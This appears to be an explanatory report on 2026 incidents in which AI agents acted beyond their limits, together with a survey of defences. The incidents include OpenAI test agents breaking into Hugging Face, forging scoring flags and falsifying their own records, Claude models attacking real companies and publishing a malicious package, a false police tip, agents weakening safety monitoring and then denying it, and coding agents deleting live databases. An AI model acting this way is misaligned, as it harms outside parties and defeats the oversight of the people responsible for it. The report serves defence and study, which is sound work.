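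| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity in its research systems | Staff began an investigation, with no reason yet to connect it to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them, and OpenAI shut the test down |

The staff who handled the June alert had recognised the message board, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand its significance in early July, around when the tests restarted. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) judges the company's monitoring inadequate.

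The alert of 19 July came from separate agent activity inside OpenAI's network that played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If those agents had been harder to detect, OpenAI might have taken even longer to make the connection.

AI that sorts its security alerts helped Hugging Face spot the attack quickly, but the company could not tell who was behind it or which model the agents used. Its staff first tried to analyse the intruder's actions with commercial AI models. The attacking agents had been running with reduced safeguards, but the commercial models had full safeguards, which blocked the work because a log of attack commands looks much like an attack. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that they ran on their own machines.

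### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI attributes the attack to how it had trained the models, to tasks that may have been impossible, and to messages from other agents.

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, which scores each attempt at a task and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If an agent cheats and the scoring system doesn't detect it, training makes cheating more likely too. In one training task, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and scored well. OpenAI later reviewed the training records and found that this kind of probing had become more common during one of the runs that produced the prototype.

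Agents' persistence on tasks they couldn't solve made the problem worse. No model had solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks in any of OpenAI's attempts. Those tasks were 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents with larger reasoning budgets also joined the board more often. Wijk and colleagues report that the benchmark's creators think 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. If they are right, models must have passed some of the "solved" tasks another way.

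OpenAI had also trained its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and it thinks they carried the habit over to unapproved channels. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90% quickly joined in. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most a few per cent took part overall. Finding the board may not have caused all of this difference, because the agents that found it were usually already looking for ways to cheat. But agents commonly went along with requests from other agents, which reached them as text they read while working, just as planted instructions do.

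The agents' written reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. The test instructions were to use only the intended flaw, and they included a warning that any other method would fail. So unclear instructions don't fully explain the attack.

### What the outside investigators found

In July, OpenAI said the agents had broken in to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about how an automated scorer worked, so they could fool it. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to generate a valid flag for any task. They did not submit these flags because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed the scorer would check their records and disqualify flags obtained the wrong way. Some also learned to falsify parts of their own activity records,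 though the investigators found only small trials of this.

The agents broke into another company to defeat a scoring check that, according to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI was not using. They could have submitted their generated flags and received full marks.

If the agents had wanted the answers, hiding the answers better might have kept them away from Hugging Face, but an agent trying to learn how it will be judged could look almost anywhere.

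The investigation had serious limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI set the dates they could cover, agreed a list of seven questions with them, and could remove any information that was not already public. It removed some context about how the prototype was trained, although its explanation depends on that training. The agreed scope did not include whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. The researchers also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 very long records. They warn that this model, which had taken part in the attack, may have described the agents too charitably.

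Forlini criticises OpenAI's report for leaving out the agents' prompt and all the messages they left for one another. Hugging Face's account of the attack contains more technical evidence. Wijk and colleagues quote many of the messages and summarise the instructions, but without the full wording, outsiders still can't judge how hard the prompt pushed the agents to succeed.

### Claude in real companies' systems

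OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations during hacking tests. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January 2026, among records that its first scan had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. In all four incidents, the prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left the connection open, so the models did not have to break out of anything.

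In the first incident, the fictional company that Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack had the same name as a real one. When the model could not reach the fictional target, it found the real company online and broke in, gaining access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In its reasoning, the model correctly identified the company as real but assumed that it was part of the exercise.

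In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package to PyPI, which the OpenAI agents had only come close to doing. It needed an email address to open an account, and it tried to obtain money for a phone number before it found a free email provider that PyPI accepted. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that was scanning new packages for malware. Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

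The third model, an internal prototype, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it recognised that the target was real.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found break-ins in six, or about one in 23,500. This rate is not very useful, because nobody knows in how many of those runs Claude came across an open connection and left it alone. The two organisations that Anthropic could reach at first had not noticed the break-ins.

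In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, which is the effort to make models behave as their developers intend. It pointed out that the newest of the three models had stopped. In a fuller assessment on 9 September, Anthropic withdrew much of this. When its researchers reran the third incident from points partway through, the model usually kept attacking, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, but it continued to attack when the researchers edited the record to make that less plausible. It stopped only when they gave it unmistakable evidence that it was not in one.

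Anthropic now blames what it calls biased reasoning, which is interpreting the evidence in whatever way allows the task to continue, and recklessness, which is continuing even though someone could get hurt. It found no sign that the models had any goal beyond finishing the exercise.

The UK AI Security Institute, working independently of Anthropic, also reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

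### Cases that were not hacking tests

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes cases in which nobody had told Claude to hack anything. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic describes the effects as minimal and these cases as much less severe than the four break-ins.

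The case that drew the most attention involved Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, which was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and sent the police a tip, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but "did not rule out form submissions".

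The police website had marked the tip as spam, so no detective spent time on it. The police learned of it only 81 days later, on 7 October, when Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

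OpenAI has also disclosed cases, starting with six in September and reaching a total of 19 by 16 October, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). They include the June breach of an Australian Medicare data portal. On 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, ABC News reported. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. These totals can't show whether the problem is growing, because OpenAI chooses what to publish and the number of agents in use is rising.

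Customers have had similar experiences. In April 2026 Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, reported that a coding agent had deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. The agent, the Cursor editor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a test environment when it came across a credential that did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host, using a token it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it could also be used to delete data. Railway later recovered the database.

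In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin told a coding agent from the company Replit to change nothing without his permission. The agent still deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, and then wrongly told him that he could not restore it.

### Do these cases share a cause?

Anthropic attributes most of the cases in its October report to what it calls persistence, meaning that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it can't finish a task. That description also fits much of what happened at OpenAI and PocketOS.

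| Case | What stood in the agent's way | What it used instead | Had anyone ruled this out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Tasks that no model had solved | Exposed credentials and software flaws | Yes, the instructions allowed only one method |
| Opus 4.7 | A fictional target it could not reach | A real company with the same name | No, the prompt set no limits on where to look |
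| Mythos 5 | No access to the fictional company's systems | A package it published itself, then stolen credentials | No, for the same reason |
| Haiku 4.5 | Nothing | An open web form | No, the instructions did not mention forms |
| PocketOS | A credential that did not match | A token from an unrelated file | Yes, according to Crane, who said its rules barred destructive commands |

The police tip is the exception, because Haiku 4.5 had no barrier to get past. Its instructions did not cover the situation, and it did something that no sensible person would have done. Better instructions might well have prevented the tip, but they did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face or, if Crane is right, the deletion at PocketOS.

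The cases also differ in what information the agents had. The OpenAI agents acknowledged in their reasoning that they were breaking the rules, while Mythos 5 wrote that nothing around it was real. Such reasoning is useful evidence but can mislead, and Anthropic regrets relying on it in July. When Crane questioned the PocketOS agent, it apologetically listed the rules it had broken. The list shows that the agent could recite the rules afterwards, but it is weak evidence of why the agent ignored them at the time.

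The systems around the agents may be another common cause. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* separates what the models did from what those systems permitted, and in nearly every case they permitted a great deal. Somebody had left credentials in public, given a token too much power or failed to check that a sandbox was closed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports other sandbox faults that models had used, though without harm to outside systems. Such faults are common, and a person who came across one during routine work would usually leave it alone. The combination of a blocked task, an agent trained to keep going and a usable credential within reach seems to be enough to cause a break-in. Companies publish the cases in which agents didn't stop and ask, so the evidence doesn't show how often they do.

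### How far do the tests resemble ordinary use?

The companies argue that their worst incidents happened in unusual conditions. The agents had orders to attack something, the usual safeguards were off, and at OpenAI many had impossible tasks with budgets far beyond what customers can buy. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily its models compromise systems outside their task. In preliminary experiments, the rate of such compromises fell by more than 99% when the models ran with the software and standing instructions that customers get. OpenAI also found that the reviewing model it offers customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the records the company checked. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely when nobody has asked Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

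A hundredfold reduction is large, but customers run far more agents than test teams do. Suppose, using invented figures, that safeguards cut the share of agents that try to break into something when a task is blocked from 1% to 0.01%. A product that handled a million blocked tasks a month would still produce about 100 attempts a month. OpenAI's result also comes from its own reconstruction of one kind of incident, and models may behave differently in situations that nobody thought to reconstruct.

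Newer models seem to behave better. In Anthropic's simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. These results don't show how often they would say the same about a real system. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks did not reveal the problem in Mythos 5.

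The tests may understate the danger in one respect, because a deployed agent usually starts with working credentials for its owner's mail, code or cloud account. OpenAI's agents started with no credentials for any outside system and had to find or steal every one they used, which took days, a great deal of computing power and previously unknown flaws. The PocketOS agent did its damage with one ordinary request and a valid token, and a hacking test would not have measured its ability to do that.

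## Which technical limits work, and what do they cost?

A defence can limit what an agent's credentials allow, what its machine can reach or which software it installs. It can also require a person to approve the agent's next action, or change how the model handles the text it reads.

### Limits on access

Least privilege protects against thieves, hijacked agents and mistakes. If PocketOS's token had only allowed changes to web addresses, the agent could not have used it to delete the company's database. But a narrow token doesn't prevent misuse within its scope, so an agent that has to email invoices can still email one to the wrong person.

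The main drawback of task-specific access is that somebody has to work out in advance what each task needs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend credentials that expire when a job is done, with a fresh one for each high-impact action. They also recommend checking permissions at every request, because an attacker can exploit an approval given at start-up and never reviewed. The Frontier Model Forum still lists access that adapts to each task as an open research question. People value agents partly for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from an inbox every day, but an agent that loses access after each run needs someone or something to restore it.

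Short-lived tokens mostly protect against theft that happens after they expire, as the example of one file and two tokens showed. They protect less against resellers who use an exposed key within minutes, and not at all against an attacker who steers the agent while its token is valid.

The agencies suggest giving each agent its own identity and keeping a register of approved agents, so that systems can refuse any key that is not on the register. Goel recommends tokens that carry only the rights of the person making the request. Employees then cannot use the company's agent to open repositories that are closed to them, but the company needs extra systems to manage the tokens, and some workflows fail when the requester's rights are too narrow.

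Keeping secrets away from the model is difficult. Vyskočil and colleagues point out that a coding agent needs a key to contact its own AI provider, and that a hijacked agent could leak that key. They conclude that the key must stay outside the container (the isolated environment in which the agent runs), where the agent can't read it. A separate program can add the key to each request as it leaves the container. A hijacked agent could still misuse the service through that program, but it could not take the key and use it elsewhere.

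Goel tested one simple defence for each of the four staged tasks described earlier, with ten runs before and ten after.

| Defence | Unsafe runs, before and after | Tasks completed, before and after | Change in running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow only the tools the task needs | 4, then 0 | 7, then 6 | +36 seconds |
| Remove secrets from the machine's settings | 10, then 0 | 10, then 10 | +23 seconds |
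| Check pipeline scripts against a policy | 10, then 0 | 10, then 10 | −208 seconds |
| Filter planted instructions out of files | 9, then 5 | 10, then 10 | +3,219 seconds |

The three defences that blocked the agent's access to something worked much better than the filter, which tried to recognise bad text. The filter was also by far the slowest, because the agent kept retrying when it ran into filtered content. With only ten runs, zero unsafe runs is compatible with a true unsafe rate of up to about 30%. The tasks were also simple, and a real deployment agent may need the secrets that Goel removed.

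### Limits on the environment

A sandbox keeps an agent away from everything else on its user's machine, such as personal files, saved passwords and unrelated projects. Vyskočil and colleagues built Terok, a sandbox for coding that treats the model, the text it reads and the code it writes as untrusted. Docker and NVIDIA offer similar products. Some sandboxes are containers, some are small virtual machines, and others rely on access controls in the operating system.

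Inside the sandbox, the agent can still follow a planted instruction and damage anything its owner puts there. It may also start a build pipeline that runs elsewhere with more powerful credentials. The sandbox can also fail to contain the agent. A setup mistake left Anthropic's test environments connected to the internet, and OpenAI's agents broke out of theirs. Terok's design assumes the container holds, so it would not address an escape like the one by OpenAI's agents. Agents doing ordinary coding are probably much less likely to try to escape than models in a hacking test with their safeguards off.

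Restricting outgoing connections can remove the third part of Willison's lethal trifecta, the ability to send data out. But a coding agent usually needs package registries and documentation, and data could leave through any permitted site that accepts uploads or messages. OpenAI's agents used an internal package store as a message board. The Frontier Model Forum describes a partial measure that stops agents from automatically opening web addresses that are not already publicly indexed. This blocks made-up addresses that carry stolen data, but it also blocks some legitimate private links.

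Banning particular commands works poorly. Vyskočil and colleagues cite reports of agents that were barred from using git, a common program for managing code, and got the same result through a Python script. An agent may do this without malice, just looking for another way to finish its task. Blocking a connection is more reliable than listing every command that might open it.

The main drawback of technical limits is upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because somebody has to configure each new capability. A developer who tires of this may turn the sandbox off or give the agent more access than the task requires.

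### Limits on software

Pinning dependencies protected users of LiteLLM's official container image in March 2026. Pins also have to cover a package's own dependencies, which was the gap in agent-framework's last clean version. Pinning also helps with skills that turn malicious after an update, if the user pinned a harmless version. However, it also stops security fixes from arriving automatically.

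The evidence for waiting a day before installing new releases comes from a few cases that researchers caught quickly. Some of those researchers were presumably looking at new releases because other people install them straight away. If everyone waited and nobody scanned them, the delay would achieve little.

Signed provenance is a digitally signed record of the source code and build pipeline that produced a package. It can expose a package that someone uploaded with a stolen publishing token, bypassing the usual pipeline. In the agent-framework attack, the malicious code was in the published packages but not in the project's repository, a mismatch that provenance checks are meant to reveal. These checks do not help when an attacker takes over the pipeline itself, as happened at LiteLLM in October.

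A software bill of materials is an inventory of the outside code in a product. A company that has one can quickly find out whether it runs a poisoned version of a component and which credentials it must replace, but the inventory does not stop an attack. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to ask for these inventories when they buy agents, and to restrict agents to an approved list of tools and versions that someone regularly checks. An approved list works best for a company whose agents do the same few jobs. It makes a coding agent less useful, because part of the agent's usefulness is that it can find and install libraries it has never used before.

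### Human approval

Asking a person to approve every action becomes less effective as the prompts accumulate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. Most prompts are for harmless commands, so this figure alone does not show carelessness. To test how well people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replace one prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

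An automated classifier that reviews each action blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught only six that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked to just under 90%.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated reviewer the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers worked in a prepared environment where a bad command could not hurt them, and people may be more careful with their own code. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found unintended serious harm in 2.4% of those that used the reviewer and 6.3% of those with manual approval. But users chose their own mode, and those who approve actions by hand may do different work. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

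People did much better in an independent experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass. Participants who approved each action separately blocked about 60% of these seven. Excluding a phone call to the airport, which nearly everyone allowed, they blocked about two thirds of the other six.

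Differences in the approval prompts may explain much of the gap between the two experiments. Yan's experiment used only 18 prompts, and each described the action in plain language, including the amount or recipient. Developers often see a line of code instead. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. The paper analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files, of which 31 involved uninformative prompts like this and 80 involved users who had turned approval off.

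Yan also tested whether people could avoid the stream of prompts by setting rules in advance. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but the group let through about 60% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% for people who approved every action separately. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. It is unclear why setting rules made people more permissive, but they may have felt that the rules had already dealt with the risk.

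Oversight may work better when the user approves a whole plan once instead of each step, as in designs described in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. Many of the plan rejections may be unrelated to security, but users are at least reading the plans. Users also seem to change how they supervise as they gain experience. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), experienced users turn on automatic approval more often than beginners but also interrupt the agent more often.

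Requiring approval at every step also removes most of the benefit of having an agent. Vyskočil and colleagues argue that it more or less turns a coding agent back into a chatbot. The six agencies would require approval only for actions where a mistake would be serious, such as deleting critical records, and would have the system's designers, rather than the agent, decide which actions those are.

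### Training the model and filtering its input

Developers can train a model to resist planted instructions, or add a filter that scans text before the model acts on it. Both are easy to adopt, because the user of a well-trained model has nothing to configure and a company can add a filter to an existing agent. The drawbacks are false alarms and extra processing.

In a test that Anthropic commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs, no injection succeeded in 720 attempts against recent Claude models with the automated reviewer on. With the reviewer and other safeguards off, the success rate averaged 0.09%, so most of the protection came from the models themselves. The reviewer mattered more for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where it cut the success rate from 19% to 5.8%. The testers had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

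These rates apply only to the attacks tested. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AutoDojo* that a filter that had blocked every fixed attack let 28% through once the attacker adapted, while some designs that restrict the agent's actions remained effective. They also found that attacks succeed far more often when the user leaves the choice of action to the text the agent reads, as in "do whatever this email asks". More specific requests are therefore a modest defence, though they mean more work for the user.

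### Separating orders from untrusted text

Another approach is to assume that some untrusted text will fool the model that reads it, and to keep that model from choosing any actions. In 2023 Willison proposed an assistant with two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and plans the work. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, adds controls on the data passed between steps. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) works through requests similar to "Send Bob the document he asked for. Its name and his email address are in my meeting notes."

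1. The privileged model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program with steps to fetch the notes, extract the document's name and Bob's address, fetch the document and send it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program. It stores the notes without showing them to the privileged model.
3. The quarantined model reads the notes and returns a document name and an email address. It cannot call any tools.
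4. The interpreter tags both values with where they came from and who may read them. The address came from the notes, which other people may have edited, so the interpreter marks it as untrusted.
5. Before sending the document, the interpreter checks a policy. If the address is one the user already trusts, the email goes out. Otherwise the interpreter can ask the user.

Suppose an attacker adds a line to the notes telling the assistant to forward the whole mailbox. The line may mislead the quarantined model, but the program has no step for forwarding a mailbox, and nothing in the notes can add one. If the attacker replaces Bob's address instead, the program runs as written but with the wrong recipient. Willison's original design would have sent the document. In CaMeL, the tag on the address triggers the policy check and the user sees an unfamiliar recipient, though a user who approves everything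 by habit will still send the document.

Planted text can also influence a decision that the program already contains. If the program is written to book the cheaper of two hotels, a false price can change which one the agent books. CaMeL also does not ensure that the quarantined model's summaries are accurate.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) compared CaMeL with undefended agents in systems where a lead agent hands tasks to specialised ones. They found that one agent can pass on untrusted text in a form that the next agent treats as an instruction from its user. Their extension, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately. The table shows attack results from 949 attempts per model, and the fall in the share of ordinary tasks completed on a different benchmark.

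| | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, average of five models | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Attack success, GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Attack success, Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Attack success, GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Fall in task completion, average of five models | – | 21.6 points | 24.8 points |
| Fall in task completion, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 | – | 13.4 points | About 14 points |

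GPT-5.5 completed fewer tasks with CaMeL, which prevented no attacks in this test because none had succeeded without it. CaMeL could still be useful with such a model because it also limits attacks nobody has thought of yet. The test used fixed attacks, whereas attackers who adapt have had some success against every leading model in large competitions. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any data policies, so their results measure only the separation of orders from text, not the check in step 5.

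The loss of usefulness can be much larger. *SecureClaw* (2026) compares CaMeL with a new system that the paper introduces. CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the new system completed 59. The new system's developers ran the test with an adapted version of CaMeL, which may have performed worse than the original.

CaMeL's privileged model must write its program without seeing any results, so it needs an exact description of what each tool returns. The programs are long, which makes CaMeL much slower than a filter, according to *ToolFence* (2026). Somebody also has to write and update the security policies. Willison is enthusiastic about the design but nervous about anything that requires ordinary users to think about security policies.

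Planning ahead is hardest when the next step depends on what the agent finds. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. These agents' plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches for the original system on a standard benchmark. Planning a fix for an unfamiliar bug could be even harder.

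Another successor, *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), catches bad plans earlier, before any tool runs. It maps every path the program could take and checks the map against rules. A rule might forbid an agent from disconnecting a computer from the network without approval from the incident team. If a path breaks a rule, the checker returns that path and the model tries to repair its plan. Rules can also cover a whole job, for instance by requiring the agent to resolve or hand over every incident ticket before it finishes. Because the map simplifies loops, the checker sometimes rejects a safe plan.

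Simpler designs also give up some capability for security. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper by 11 researchers whose patterns gain security by preventing agents from "solving arbitrary tasks". A company that needs an agent for one well-defined job may lose little by this, but someone who wants a general assistant loses much more.

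### The six-agency guidance

In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the six agencies, two of them American, sort the risks into five groups.

| Risk group | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker impersonates it |
| Design and configuration | Systems rely on outdated permissions, or a break-in spreads because nobody separated them |
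| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in a harmful way, misleads people or obeys an attacker |
| Structure | A fault or a malicious tool affects other agents connected to it |
| Accountability | Nobody can work out which agent or decision caused the harm |

The groups overlap, and one incident can involve most of them. The break-in at Hugging Face involved harmful behaviour, weak separation between systems, and agents passing stolen credentials to one another.

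Much of the advice matches the defences above: minimal access, separate identities, isolation, approved components and human approval for serious actions. The agencies recommend using several of these at once so that one failure does not expose everything. They also tell organisations to make agents stop and ask when a situation is unclear, and to keep a way to undo an agent's actions. PocketOS had neither protection when its agent encountered a mismatched credential.

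The agencies advise organisations to start with clearly defined, low-risk tasks and to give agents more access and independence only as testing supports it. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, since simplifying or dropping the task may be safer. Until standards and testing methods mature, they recommend putting containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency. They do not say how companies that already let agents write and release much of their software should scale back to this more cautious approach.

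### Is established security practice enough?

The agencies want organisations to handle agents within their existing security frameworks, arguing that AI systems "are fundamentally IT systems". Goel similarly argues that many of the risks come from excessive access and not from new kinds of flaw. The incidents strongly support this view. Cancelling a leaked key on time would have stopped the October attack on LiteLLM and narrower permissions would have helped at PocketOS and Cline, and both are established measures.

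The Frontier Model Forum argues instead that agents create security problems that existing frameworks "were not designed to address". Its members build and sell agents, so they have some reason to present the problem as new and shared, but EchoLeak illustrates their point. Copilot was supposed to read both the employee's email and the company's documents, and the employee was entitled to see both, so reading them broke no ordinary access rules. The harm came from letting a stranger's email influence what Copilot did with the documents, and a permission list does not record that kind of influence.

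The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The agencies acknowledge that controls designed for people do not always suit agents, and the Forum recommends conventional limits on access and networks. CaMeL applies decades-old ideas, including the capabilities Hardy preferred in 1988, to a new kind of program.

Established practice looks sufficient for an agent that does a narrow job, where its owner can remove private data, untrusted text or the ability to send things out. It is also the better place to start, because it would have prevented or greatly reduced most of the damage in the known incidents. An assistant that has to read strangers' messages, search private files and send replies needs more protection. CaMeL and its successors offer the strongest protection available for that combination, but they still lower task completion by about 13 to 14 points with the best models tested,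 and many users would probably switch them off.

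## What can a single firm see and stop?

Four companies had a part in the PocketOS deletion. Anthropic trained the model, Cursor built the agent around it, PocketOS left a powerful token in a file, and Railway accepted that token as permission to delete a database. Each could probably have prevented the loss, but each saw only part of what was happening. Railway, for instance, received a valid request and had no way to know that the agent was supposed to be working in a test environment.

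### Who holds which control

The Frontier Model Forum divides responsibility for agent security among developers, who train the models; deployers, who offer agents to users; suppliers of tools and the software that runs the agent; third parties, such as shops and websites that agents visit; and users. It recommends fitting security advice to what each group directly controls. The table below does this for the organisations involved in the incidents so far.

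| Organisation | What it can see | What it can stop | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Prompts, reasoning and tool calls that pass through its own service | An account or a type of request | Whether the user has permission to enter the target system |
| Agent maker | Tool calls and their results | A risky action, by blocking it or asking the user | Everything the user's credentials allow |
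| Deploying organisation | Its own accounts and logs | The agent's access | Break-ins at its suppliers |
| Cloud provider | Sign-ins, network traffic and bills | A server or an account | Why a customer's program is making a request |
| Registry operator | Who publishes a package, and how often people download it | A release or a publisher | What the package does on users' machines |
| Outside service | The request and its credential | The credential | What the user asked the agent to do |

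The Forum's list has no entry for cloud providers or package registries, although registries ended several of the attacks on open-source software by removing the malicious releases. The Forum expects little of outside services, noting only that some may be able to detect how much authority an agent has. Most can't do this yet, because common sign-in standards identify the user and not the agent.

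The Forum also excludes attackers who run their own agents. A company that uses no agents but is attacked by one therefore has no clear place in the scheme.

The scheme also works less well when one organisation fills several roles, because there are fewer others to check it. In its July tests, OpenAI was the developer, deployer, tool supplier and user. But sharing the work between organisations can also leave gaps. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet.

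An organisation can limit an AI agent's access only if it knows the agent exists. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* cites an AvePoint survey in which one in five organisations could not say whether their employees were using unauthorised AI tools. AvePoint sells data security products, so it has an interest in the result.

### How developers watch and restrict their models

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can check what goes in and out. Classifiers block prohibited requests as they arrive, other monitors review records afterwards, and staff ban accounts. Anthropic banned the accounts it linked to the 2025 espionage campaign, but by then the attackers had broken into several organisations.

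The developer can also read the model's written reasoning, which no one else in the table is likely to have in full. Misuse can still be hard to spot. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, points out that installing a package, looking up a credential and sending a request each look ordinary, and that a break-in is recognizable only from the sequence. An attacker can make that sequence harder to see by spreading the steps over several accounts.

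Developers also restrict who may use their models' strongest hacking abilities. Anthropic's generally available models, such as Claude Fable 5, come with classifiers that block malware development and similar work, while selected partners can use Mythos 5 without those cyber safeguards. Axios reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both released some models to selected partners first. Tiered access can spare defenders refusals like those Hugging Face met in July, but only if the defenders are approved before they need the access.

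### OpenAI's plan after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI already monitored the reasoning of many models in training and of most of its internal coding agents. But those monitors did not run on the tests that led to the attack, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company's plan, published on 26 August, covers containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response.

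To contain agents, OpenAI is limiting its research computers' outgoing connections to a short list of approved destinations. It also bars high-risk jobs from reaching the internet indirectly, which is how the July agents got out. Untrusted code must run in a virtual machine behind two separate layers of network controls, so a single unknown flaw should no longer be enough for an escape.

OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of reasoning and actions whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

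On 27 June, staff traced an alert to ExploitGym and advised that the run could continue. Under this rule, they would first have to show that the alert was false, though someone might still argue that a hacking test naturally produces hacking.

The rule also leaves time for damage. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so notification and the decision to pause could together take an hour. Agents working at the pace seen at Hugging Face could take roughly 160 actions in that time. An hour would still be much shorter than the nine days OpenAI took in July, and the company eventually wants severe cases to trigger an automatic shutdown.

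OpenAI reports that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But it refined its monitoring with hindsight from that incident, so this is weak evidence about how well the system would catch a different one.

As part of its alignment work, OpenAI is training models to recognise a broken task and then ask for help or stop. It also wants them to distrust instructions from other agents that lack the authority to give them. The incident response rules will specify who must be told about a problem, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. With clearer rules, the right people might have learned of the agents' message board in May.

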